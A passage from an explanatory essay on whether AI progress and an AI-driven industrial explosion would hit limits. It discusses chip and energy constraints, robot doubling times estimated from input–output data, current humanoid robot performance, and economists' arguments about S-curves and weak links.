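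Returns to research must fall below 1 before software reaches its limit, but nobody knows how high that limit is. Eth and Davidson see no reason to think it is just above human level. They expect that training the first AI systems able to automate AI research will take far more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood, so software should still have a lot of room to improve.

As with copper and lithium, the amount of improvement still possible affects the final level much more than the date it is reached. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, a thousandfold improvement takes 17.5 months and a millionfold improvement takes less than 19. But the last doubling of the millionfold improvement would take only 18 hours, and a minimum generation time would slow progress long before doublings became that short.

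### Chips and electricity

More chips would relieve several of these limits, since they can run more AI researchers, more experiments and larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. If software efficiency also triples each year, the number of AI researchers the chips could run grows about tenfold a year. If chip supply stopped growing, that number would only triple each year.

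The compute used for the largest training runs has grown even faster, by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. It cannot outpace the total supply forever, because each run would have to last longer or take a larger share of the world's chips. Companies can also move chips from one use to another. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Such a shift can produce a burst of progress, but the share cannot grow beyond 100%.

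Electricity is another flow limit. Suppose AI used 1% of the world's electricity and its computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year. If chips became no more efficient, AI would need all of today's supply in less than four years. If each unit of electricity powered 40% more computing every year, AI would reach that point in about five and a half years. Today's growth in computing capacity therefore cannot continue for long without far more power stations or much faster gains in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues add that a shortage of capital, or a slow-growing wider economy, could also limit that growth.

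AI can help relieve these shortages by designing better chips and earning money to buy more of them. Chip research has had high returns. 80,000 Hours reports that investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. That is almost five doublings of computing power for each doubling of investment, more than most estimates for software.

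Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself. It gives better chip technology about 65%, and the production of more chips about 80%. These two chip loops are slower, though, because a new generation of chips usually takes years to design and manufacture, whereas a company can use improved software almost immediately. The speed of chip production also depends on how fast machines and factories can make more of themselves.

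## Robots that build robots

A manufacturer that buys more machines soon needs more people to run them. Factories can't make people, so industrial economies grow much more slowly than their equipment would allow. Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories would be of little use without people to staff them.

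If robots and AI did all the work, factories would make the workforce too. Von Neumann's assumption that labour can expand without limit would then be realistic, and there could be an industrial explosion, in which the economy grows as fast as its equipment can reproduce.

Binder expects that AI able to do any remote job could also control robots, because some of those jobs require spatial reasoning and an understanding of how objects move. Building the robots' bodies is less of an obstacle than controlling them. A fairly simple machine can do skilled work if its operator is skilled, as people have shown since the late 1940s by handling radioactive material with remote-controlled arms.

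### Three stages

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect physical production to take off later and more slowly than AI research. Data about physical work is scarce, and a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI model takes to train. They divide this takeoff into three stages.

In the first stage, which needs no new robots, AI systems watch manual workers through cameras and microphones, advise them, and reorganise the companies they work for. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from better workers, threefold from better-run companies and twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs. That seems too high, because only about a third of the productivity gap between American factories comes from management, research, computing and education. The rest comes from pricing, location and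 measurement errors. A tenfold increase would also require far more steel and electricity, which advice alone cannot supply.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Many would be humanoid at first, because existing equipment is designed for human bodies. Growth can then compound because the factories together make everything needed to build more factories, including the robots.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things at the scale of atoms. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, while a self-sufficient industry has to start from ore and sunlight, so the comparison makes fast doubling look easier than it would be.

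### Two quick estimates

Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long robots would take to double at the start of the second stage. One way compares what factories produce with what they cost. They write that US manufacturers produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 using $5.4 billion of physical capital (buildings and equipment), but they must have meant trillions. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025) puts manufacturing's value added, its output minus the goods and services it bought, at $2,684.5 billion. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reproduces government data, puts its fixed assets at $5,464 billion. The error doesn't affect the result because only the ratio matters. Manufacturing takes about two years to produce as much value as its fixed assets are worth. The time would be somewhat shorter for physical capital alone, because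 fixed assets also include software and research.

These two years are strictly a payback time, though Davidson and Hadshar treat them as a doubling time. If all the output became new equipment and nothing wore out, the doubling time would be 17 months. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten their estimate to a year or less, because AI could run factories day and night and manage them better than people do.

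The other way to estimate the doubling time is to compare a robot's cost with the value of its work. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and as well as the most productive people, might do the work of six workers, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But to double the number of robots, companies would also have to build new factories quickly, which raises the estimate to one or two years. Savings on engineers and managers lower it to about one year.

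Both estimates count dollars regardless of what they buy. Almost half of manufacturing's value added in 2022 came from non-durable goods, such as food and paper, and food can't be used to build robots. A better estimate has to track what each industry needs from the others.

### Growth rates from industry data

In a 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the von Neumann growth rate of an economy that uses the methods of 2017 but has no human workers. The calculation combines the 2017 input–output tables for 398 US industries, which record what each industry buys from every other, with data on how much equipment each industry has and how fast it wears out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input–output tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to predict America's 1950 steel needs to within a couple of percentage points.

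The calculation replaces every worker with a share of a data centre, and each manual worker with a share of a robot as well. A $30,000 robot body that works around the clock pays for itself in six weeks if an hour of its work is worth $30. For the AI that controls it, Binder uses an estimate that a quadrillion operations per second could match a human brain. At that rate, a server that costs $425,000, including its building and cooling, replaces about 130 full-time workers and pays for itself in less than three weeks.

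The table shows how the yearly growth rate falls as the calculation includes more costs. Each row also includes the costs in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Factories keep today's hours | Factories run day and night, with normal stoppages | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining, oil and gas that need twice as much equipment | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
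| Time to build and deliver | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption by people | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, because robots could repair machines and change tools faster than people, but equipment would still need to cool down. The growth rate before consumption would then be 0.59 to 0.95 a year, so the economy would double every 9 to 14 months. Less detailed data for other industrial countries give similar results.

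In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output today to 17%, and construction from 4.7% to almost 20%. Robot manufacturing would account for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%.

Robots and computing therefore slow growth very little at the assumed prices. If they cost ten times as much, the series' tables show the growth rate falling from 0.79 to 0.46 with factories running day and night, and the doubling time rising from about 10 months to 18, although Binder writes that such an increase would make no significant difference. The estimate for the brain could also be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, so the first AI systems able to do all this work might cost much more to run. Computing has been getting cheaper quickly, which would reduce the problem over time.

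Energy is a bigger weakness. Doubling the equipment needed for mining, oil and gas, which is meant to cover both poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels, leaves a growth rate of 0.70 a year. But *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that, before delays, an economy running on solar panels and batteries at the costs expected in 2030 would grow at only 0.45 a year, and a nuclear-powered one at 0.50. With delays, the solar economy would double about every 21 months. Even this estimate assumes batteries that last four hours, which is too short for factories that run all night.

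The calculation assumes an average delay of one month before new equipment starts work, and six months for new buildings. The six-month figure fits a factory that takes a year to build. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If the average delay for buildings were two years, the rate would fall from 0.79 to about 0.48, even without higher mining costs.

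The last row of the table depends on how much people choose to consume. Economists often use this formula:

growth rate = (λ − ρ)/η

Here λ is the von Neumann growth rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The figures in the table are for ρ = 0.1 per year and η = 1.5. At these values, people consume a little less than half of the output that could go into growth, and the economy doubles every 15 to 26 months. Nobody knows whether people in such an economy would behave this way.

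### Methods that suit robots

Labour was expensive in 2017, so companies used a lot of equipment to save on workers. American industry in 1947 used more workers and less equipment for the same output. If labour were free, the 1947 economy could have grown more than twice as fast as the 2017 economy. If robots are cheap, an old-fashioned steel mill with 50 workers might be a better choice than a modern one with five workers and far more machinery.

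An economy without human workers could also do without offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. If factories run day and night, this change alone raises the growth rate from about 0.68 to 0.88 a year. Adding older methods, better management and cheaper equipment that wears out sooner could raise the rate to between 1 and 2 a year, doubling the economy every four to eight months. The saving on offices is the most certain of these gains. The savings from older methods are harder to judge, because only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough to compare with those of earlier decades.

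Smaller equipment could shorten the doubling time further. One engineer estimated that a self-copying workshop with everything at a fifth of its normal size would double in about five weeks, although ovens and electric motors don't speed up in the same way when they shrink.

### Growth that speeds up

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make things as they gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar reason that if robots and other machines become twice as easy to make, they will multiply twice as fast. They collected estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve. The estimates are about 3 for the economy as a whole, 2 to 10 for energy industries and only 0.2 for computer chips, an extreme case. Based on these estimates, they expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

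The table shows what this would mean if the first doubling took 12 months.

| Doublings needed before the growth rate doubles | Length of the fourth doubling (months) | Time for ten doublings (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| The growth rate never changes | 12 | 10 |

In the first three rows, growth is singular in the mathematics, but a minimum construction time would prevent that in practice.

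Cheaper robots alone would hardly speed up growth. In Binder's calculation, free robots and computing raise the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85. To double the rate, construction, machinery, metals and power would also have to produce the same output with half as much equipment. Past learning is a poor guide to how fast that could happen, because much of it saved labour rather than equipment. American companies gained experience between 1947 and 2017, but the country's von Neumann growth rate fell by more than half. Companies in a robot economy would have much stronger reasons to save equipment, but these learning curves don't show how quickly they would succeed.

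### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to start growing at these rates immediately. Suppose investors put a fraction f of its output each year into a separate, fully automated economy that reinvests everything it makes. If v is the value of the equipment needed for each dollar of yearly output, total output doubles after

t = ln(1 + λv/f)/λ

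years. With a λ of 0.6 a year and a v of 3, investing 13% of output doubles production in about four and a half years. Investing only 0.1% doubles it in about twelve and a half. Because of the logarithm, 130 times less investment takes less than three times as long.

Binder also modelled the transition with 71 industries, each of which can grow only as fast as its equipment and supplies allow. In the model, people keep consuming at least as much as they do now. Machinery and metal production double within months because the economy can divert resources to them from many other activities. Electricity generation takes much longer to double, since it is already large and requires a lot of equipment. Because everything else needs energy, the output of utilities (electricity, gas and water) is a rough measure of the economy's size.

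| Assumptions | First doubling of utilities (years) | Second doubling (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Today's working hours, no construction delays | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Work day and night, no construction delays | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Work day and night, half-year delays, half of output invested | 4.3 | 2.3 |

The second doubling takes about half as long as the first because the economy spends the first four years reaching the right mix of industries. This is the turnpike effect described earlier.

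Converting old buildings and equipment would save only a few months. The country has about $50 trillion of them, but most are houses, shops, hospitals and the like, which people still need and would make poor factories. Investing more than about 70% of output does not help either, because the machinery and construction industries cannot expand any faster. With one-year delays and only 30% of output invested, the first doubling takes almost seven years.

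The timetable begins when AI and robots can do every job. It leaves out the years before investors believe in them and the mistakes that companies would make in building the first automated factories. But industry might already have started to change by then, which would shorten the transition.

### How fast robot production grows now

Input–output tables average over whole industries, so they can miss a shortage of one small part. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, looks at robots and their parts in more detail. It estimates that robot production doubles about every three years on average, with large differences between types.

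| Type of robot | Number made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Humanoid production grows quickly partly because it started from almost nothing. Many buyers want the robots for research or marketing, so the trend is weak evidence of how fast companies could make useful ones.

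Robot production could speed up if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. During the Second World War, the annual growth of American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. Based on several such cases, Denain and Rivière think robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones could reach doubling times of 10 to 16 months. Binder's range is similar but applies to the whole economy, whereas theirs applies to one industry expanding with the help of all the others.

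Most of a humanoid's parts, such as cameras and batteries, are plentiful. Production is limited most by precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. In Denain and Rivière's typical design, a humanoid needs six reducers of one type and four of another. The world makes about 3 million of the first type and 2 million of the second a year, enough for at most 500,000 humanoids, or about 30 times as many as it made in 2025. Robots with more dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers.

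This limit could rise, because reducers don't need the extreme precision or clean rooms of chip-making. In a case Denain and Rivière consider, demand surges at the end of 2027, and by the end of 2030 companies could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Production would rise little in the first year, because a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. If each robot did the work of four people, as Binder assumes, 10 million robots would replace 40 million full-time workers.

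Denain and Rivière assume that people run the whole expansion and leave out robots that help build robots. Their figures therefore suit the first few years of an industrial explosion. Binder's transition model, which has about 20 million robots at work after four years, is roughly consistent with those figures.

### What robots can do in 2026

Factories already use humanoid robots, but only for a few simple jobs. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), the general manager of Aitu, which makes sewing robots, says the robots can do individual steps well but cannot run a whole production process without people. Aitu's robots separate pieces of cloth correctly 97% of the time when they work with a single type of garment and fabric. In another factory, a robot called the G2 makes holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with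 about 18 for a worker.

Other robots are much slower than people. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a workshop where about a dozen humanoids load parts into machines. They succeed more than 98% of the time, but they take 35 to 40 seconds per part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. Jacobs, in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*, reports that the Walker S2, from the Chinese company UBTech, is 30 to 50% as productive as a human worker. UBTech hopes to reach 80% by 2027.

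A robot working at 40% of human speed would still do as much as 1.7 people working 40-hour weeks if it ran every hour of the week. But after a year, the robots in the workshop had run for only about 1,000 of a possible 8,760 hours. Aitu estimates that its robot would pay for itself in about 18 months, 13 times as long as the six weeks in Binder's calculation, though part of the gap is due to lower wages in China.

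Robot bodies are getting easier to make. Fox News' *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China* describes a production line that finishes a humanoid every 30 minutes, or about 10,000 a year, and calls software the main remaining problem. Homes and warehouses are unpredictable, and even the robots in the workshop needed about 15,000 practice attempts before they could hold parts steadily. Better AI could quickly make robots more capable, since one software update can improve thousands of them at once. But City News Service reports that humanoids are not expected to do more technical work in car factories, such as welding and painting, for at least eight years.

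That forecast matters because the growth rates in Binder's tables apply only if robots can do every necessary job. Otherwise, the number of available workers limits growth, much as imported parts limited the lunar factory. Binder replies that people freed from other jobs could do the remaining work. If only one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, before it needed more workers. But most of the workforce would have to be retrained for the same few tasks.

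### Could chip factories keep up?

Chips are the hardest parts of a robot economy to make quickly. A commenter on Binder's series suggested that advanced chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling all of industry every year, because it has long lead times and needs very complex equipment.

The usual reply is that chips make up a small share of all equipment, so the economy can build extra chip factories early without slowing much. If a chip factory takes three years to reach full production, companies in an economy that grows at 0.59 a year must always build for about 5.9 times the current demand. This is expensive for the chip industry but slows the whole economy only a little.

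The reply works for steady growth that companies can foresee. At the start of an industrial explosion, few companies would have ordered the extra factories three years earlier, and AI data centres would compete with robots for the available chips. The machines that print the most advanced chips would be especially hard to multiply, although robots might be able to use older kinds of chip for many purposes. Binder's more detailed calculation of steady growth gives each industry its own delays, with extra time for chip factories to start up. But the model of the transition has only 71 industries, and Binder accepts that a chip shortage could be hidden inside a larger industry. A chip shortage could therefore delay the first few doublings by years without lowering the economy's eventual growth rate.

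### Would anyone want so much?

In the fastest-growing economy, most output would be machines and factories, which their owners could use to build more. This is one reply to another commenter, who asked who would buy all the goods, since hardly anyone wants a new car every other day. Consumer demand would also take time to satisfy. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings.

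After that, owners would need another reason to keep expanding, such as an arms race, rivalry between companies, or enormous religious or political projects. The commenter objected that these are particular scenarios, not what economic growth normally leads to. That is a fair objection to the later doublings, but the first three would already transform the world.

People might also prefer to consume more now and accept slower growth. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double about every 20 months, as would the goods and services people received. But a country that reinvested less could fall behind its competitors. Suppose two countries start out equal and could both grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will have more than twice the second's output after two years.

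Governments could forbid or slow the process. Binder replies that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, so if one country refused, another would allow it and soon be much richer. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage here and lead in industry even after losing the race to build the most capable AI.

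A small permissive country would still lack closure, the ability to make every part its machines need. Binder's growth rates are for an economy with hundreds of industries, and a country that had to import its chips or gear reducers could grow only as fast as its suppliers allowed. A few governments that controlled such parts could therefore slow everyone else, at least until others learned to make them. To do this, they would have to agree with one another and keep refusing very large profits.

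Input–output data cannot predict whether they would. A reader who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder similarly wrote that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood."

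## What an eventual limit says about AI takeoff

Growth slows or stops when a stock runs out, a flow is fully used or distance slows expansion. AI progress will almost certainly level off too, as some critics argue, but that doesn't support their conclusion that an explosive takeoff is unlikely. Growth can be fast and large before it reaches a limit. Bacteria in a flask, for example, can multiply a millionfold in seven hours before they level off.

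### The argument from limits

Hartmann (2023), in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, starts from the fact that nothing grows exponentially forever. One constraint is enough to end exponential growth, so anyone who expects it to continue has to claim that there are no constraints. Hartmann names five constraints that AI will meet. Chips were improving more slowly. Algorithms tend to improve most early on, as sorting methods did between 1956 and 1959. Developers had already used much of the best text on the internet. New knowledge requires experiments, which take time. The world is too chaotic for even a very intelligent system to predict far ahead.

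Hartmann accepts that a limit would come too late if AI reached it only after using up the universe. His conclusion therefore also depends on his claim that AI will reach the limits when it knows roughly as much as people do, give or take a factor of ten.

The philosopher Thorstad makes a more careful case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This would take sustained growth. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and it takes 20 years even if the quantity doubles every two. World population grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad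 reasonably asks people who predict an intelligence explosion for strong reasons to think the growth will last, and concludes that a past trend isn't one.

Another of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad's main example from computing is chip research, whose productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. But chips became about a million times as powerful over roughly the same period, so computing power grew much faster than the effort that went into it. If the chips had been doing the research, progress would have sped up. Falling productivity alone therefore doesn't rule out an explosion.

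### How high, how fast, and what runs short

The argument from limits conflates three questions: how high the ceiling is, how fast growth is toward it, and which input runs short first. The table shows how long a logistic curve takes to reach half its ceiling.

| Ceiling compared with the starting level | Time if the early doublings take three months | Time if the early doublings take two years |
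|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 months | 6 years |
| 1,000 times | 2.5 years | 20 years |
| 1 million times | 5 years | 40 years |

Growth ends in all six cases, but a 500-fold increase in two and a half years would be explosive by any ordinary standard.

Hartmann's argument works only if the ceiling on AI ability is low. Thomas Larsen, commenting on the essay, agrees that AI progress will follow an S-curve but expects it to level off far above human ability. Larsen notes that neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, far more slowly than computer chips switch, and that a human brain has to be small enough for birth. People also learn from much less data than language models do, so better learning methods must exist. Hartmann replies that evolution may have done part of the learning in advance, which weakens the point about data but not the other two.

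Even if no AI system ever became more capable than a person, the number of systems could still grow. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, calculate how many virtual researchers the world's Nvidia chips could run if AI software were as efficient as the brain. The number for early 2026 is about 10 million, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and it has doubled about every ten months for six years. A shortage stops growth only if nothing else can make up for it. Hartmann may be right that individual chips are improving more slowly, but companies bought so many more of them that total computing power kept growing fast.

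### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

On a logistic curve, a quantity at 1% of its ceiling still grows at 99% of the unlimited rate, and at 10% of the ceiling it grows at 90% of that rate. The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and at first doubles every year.

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1 million | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 256 | 204 |
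| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31,728 | 970 |

After five years, the two curves with ceilings differ by only 3%. A measurement error of that size would hide whether the quantity can still grow 30-fold or 30,000-fold.

Real processes need not follow the logistic equation, which can make their limits even harder to predict. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a curve that is perfectly exponential until it reaches half of its ceiling. Before that point, no one could estimate the ceiling, even with unlimited error-free data. Sales of a new product can behave like this if the enthusiasts who buy it first are unlike everyone else.

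People who fit S-curves to early data also tend to put the turning point close to the present. In a simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues found that each new forecast put the turning point later, until the real turning point arrived. A paper from July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would peak that October, with 14 million infections in total. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. Forecasters have repeatedly announced an imminent peak in world oil production since the 1950s, although they had plenty of data and knew that the stock was finite. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) confirms statistically that data from the early and middle parts of a logistic curve leave an extremely wide range of possible values for its ceiling.

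*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The curve's turning point falls on 6 June 2025, and the paper presents this as evidence that a plateau is plausible, not as a forecast. A logistic curve can at most double after its turning point. But according to Chan and colleagues, task length has doubled about every three months since 2024, so it would have passed that limit within months.

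This doesn't show that the real ceiling is far away. A quantity at 10% of its ceiling still looks almost exponential but has just over three doublings left. The measure is also open to dispute. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analyses METR's data with different statistical models and questions how useful such task lengths are as a measure of ability.

Predicting where growth will stop requires knowing what will stop it. A biologist who knows that sugar limits a culture's growth can predict its final size on the first day by weighing the sugar. Nobody can yet make a similar prediction for AI, because nobody knows how much better the software could become.

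### One S-curve after another

A technology can level off without ending the trend it belongs to. Suppose one kind of chip improves tenfold and stops, then a second kind improves on it tenfold, and a third does the same. Performance has risen a thousandfold, and the overall path may look exponential. Someone could correctly predict each chip's limit and still be wrong about the trend. But successors don't always appear, which is why airliners fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s.

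American income per person has grown by an average of about 2% a year since 1870. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises work by Charles Jones, points out that electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. Growth also did not speed up when computers became about 100 million times more powerful. Perhaps the economy needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2%, and AI will also only help maintain that rate.

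This history is good evidence that a powerful technology need not speed up growth. It is weaker evidence about AI that could do every job, because none of the earlier inventions could replace workers altogether. Steady growth is also fairly recent. Trammell and Korinek note that growth clearly accelerated with the Industrial Revolution.

### Weak links

Many economists expect scarce inputs, which Jones calls weak links, to slow growth long before any physical limit does. The space shuttle Challenger was destroyed in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold, and better engines or computers would not have saved it. Similarly, an economy can be extremely good at most tasks and still be held back by the rest.

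Suppose AI becomes a times as productive at tasks that make up a share s of all costs, while people do the other tasks as before. If output starts at 1, a simple formula for its new level is

1/output = s/a + (1 − s)

For comparison, if a third of a journey's time is spent on the motorway, covering that stretch instantly would still leave two-thirds of the time, so the average speed would rise by only 50%.

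The result depends on how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 1 or above, unlimited output from some tasks can make total output unlimited. The journey formula is the case where σ is 0.5. For any σ below 1, making the automated tasks infinitely productive multiplies output by

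(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Output if σ is 0.3 | Output if σ is 0.5 | Output if σ is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All office and other mental work (a third of costs) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of costs | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The formula comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026). *Past Automation and Future A.I* also projects how AI might affect growth. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In the model, machines improve about 5 percentage points a year faster than people, σ is 0.5, and automation also speeds up research. These settings come from a January 2026 draft, in which Jones and Tonetti warned that the numbers would change, mainly because of the reliance on ChatGPT.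 In March, they lowered σ to 0.3 and the machines' advantage to 3.6 points.

| Version and assumption | Extra income per person by 2040 | Extra income per person by 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| January, past patterns continue | 4% | 19% |
| January, and AI makes research 25% more productive | 22% | 73% |
| March, past patterns continue | 3% | 13% |
| March, all machines improve as fast as computers have | 140% | Infinite in the model, unless some essential tasks always need people |

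The extra income is relative to an economy that keeps growing at its initial rate. The last row shows that weak links delay an explosion but don't rule it out. The length of the delay depends on how fast machines improve and take over tasks. A final limit matters much less. Incomes are almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or 3% of tasks always need people.

The formula for infinitely productive tasks doesn't account for workers who change jobs. Binder argues that if 19 out of 20 tasks were automated, the people who had done them could move to the twentieth, so output could rise 20-fold even when σ is zero. Binder expects people to have automated the last tasks by then.

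Jones and Tonetti also let workers move, so the main disagreement is about timing. In the March version, the share of tasks that people do initially shrinks by 1.7% a year. At that pace, machines would take about 175 years to take over 95% of the tasks people do today, although automation speeds up in the model. Binder starts with AI that can already do those tasks. They also measure different things. Binder counts only physical output, such as steel and robots, which could still double every year in an economy short of babysitters.

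The model may miss ways in which AI differs from earlier machines. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the model improve all tasks together, whereas companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers who could multiply. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once the scarce input is no longer human labour. He or she expects robots with general human ability by about 2030, which would raise economic growth to at least 30% a year by 2040. The 2030 date looks early, since factory robots in 2026 do only a few simple jobs and often work at half of human speed. But even if robots with general ability came ten years later, a projection based on past automation would be much too low from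 then on.

AI could be dangerous even while economic growth is slow. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay AI's benefits but may speed up its harms, because breaking one link can be enough to cause damage. An AI system that is superhuman only at programming would add little to total output, but someone could use it to attack the financial system.

### When growth would speed up

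Trammell and Korinek work out what automation would have to do for growth to accelerate. If machines can replace workers in production, including the production of machines, growth jumps to the rate at which machines can multiply. If each generation of machines is also better than the last at building the next, growth is super-exponential.

Automating only research has a less certain effect. Growth then sustains itself if the returns to research are at least 1. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one-third for the whole economy, which is too low for self-sustaining growth and far below the estimates for chips and software. Even with low returns, a temporary burst of research could lead to machines that automate production.

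If machines do both, the condition is easier to meet. Let K be the number of machines and A the level of technology, and suppose that

output is proportional to A × K^α

growth rate of A is proportional to K^ξ / A^β

Here α and ξ measure how strongly extra machines raise output and research, and β measures how quickly easy ideas run out. Growth is super-exponential if

ξ/(1 − α) > β

Suppose ξ is 1 and β is 3, which matches the low returns of one-third. If production still depends heavily on people, α might be a third. The left side is then 1.5, and growth slows. If machines replace people and only land and other natural resources remain scarce, α might be 0.95, because less than 5% of income today goes to natural resources. The left side is then 20, and growth accelerates, even though ideas are no easier to find.

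The value of 0.95 depends on the share going to natural resources staying at 5% however large the economy becomes. If machines and better technology cannot make up for scarce land or energy, that share will rise towards 100% and growth will eventually stop. The formula is therefore more reliable for early doublings than for late ones.

### Where the comparison with replicators fails

A bacterium's offspring grow at nearly the same rate as it does and need nearly the same resources, so a biologist can treat both as fixed. An AI system that redesigns its successors can change both, though not necessarily fast enough to make growth accelerate.

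Copying an AI system takes almost no resources, so copies can fill the available chips at once instead of growing along an S-curve, which levels off gradually near its limit. If chip production stalled, growth could therefore slow suddenly.

When their sugar runs out, bacteria can switch only to foods they can already digest, whereas people and AI systems can look for new substitutes. Hartmann expected a shortage of good text to hold AI back, but developers turned to training on tasks that a computer can check, which moved the limit without removing it. Some inputs, such as energy, have no substitute.

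Finally, people can stop AI development while every input is still plentiful. World population growth slowed largely because families chose to have fewer children, not because food ran out. Governments can also intervene quickly. Binder mentions that days after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, the United States temporarily put export controls on it. Holding back a whole industry for years would be much harder, because if automated economies doubled every year, a country that started two years before its rival would have four times the output.
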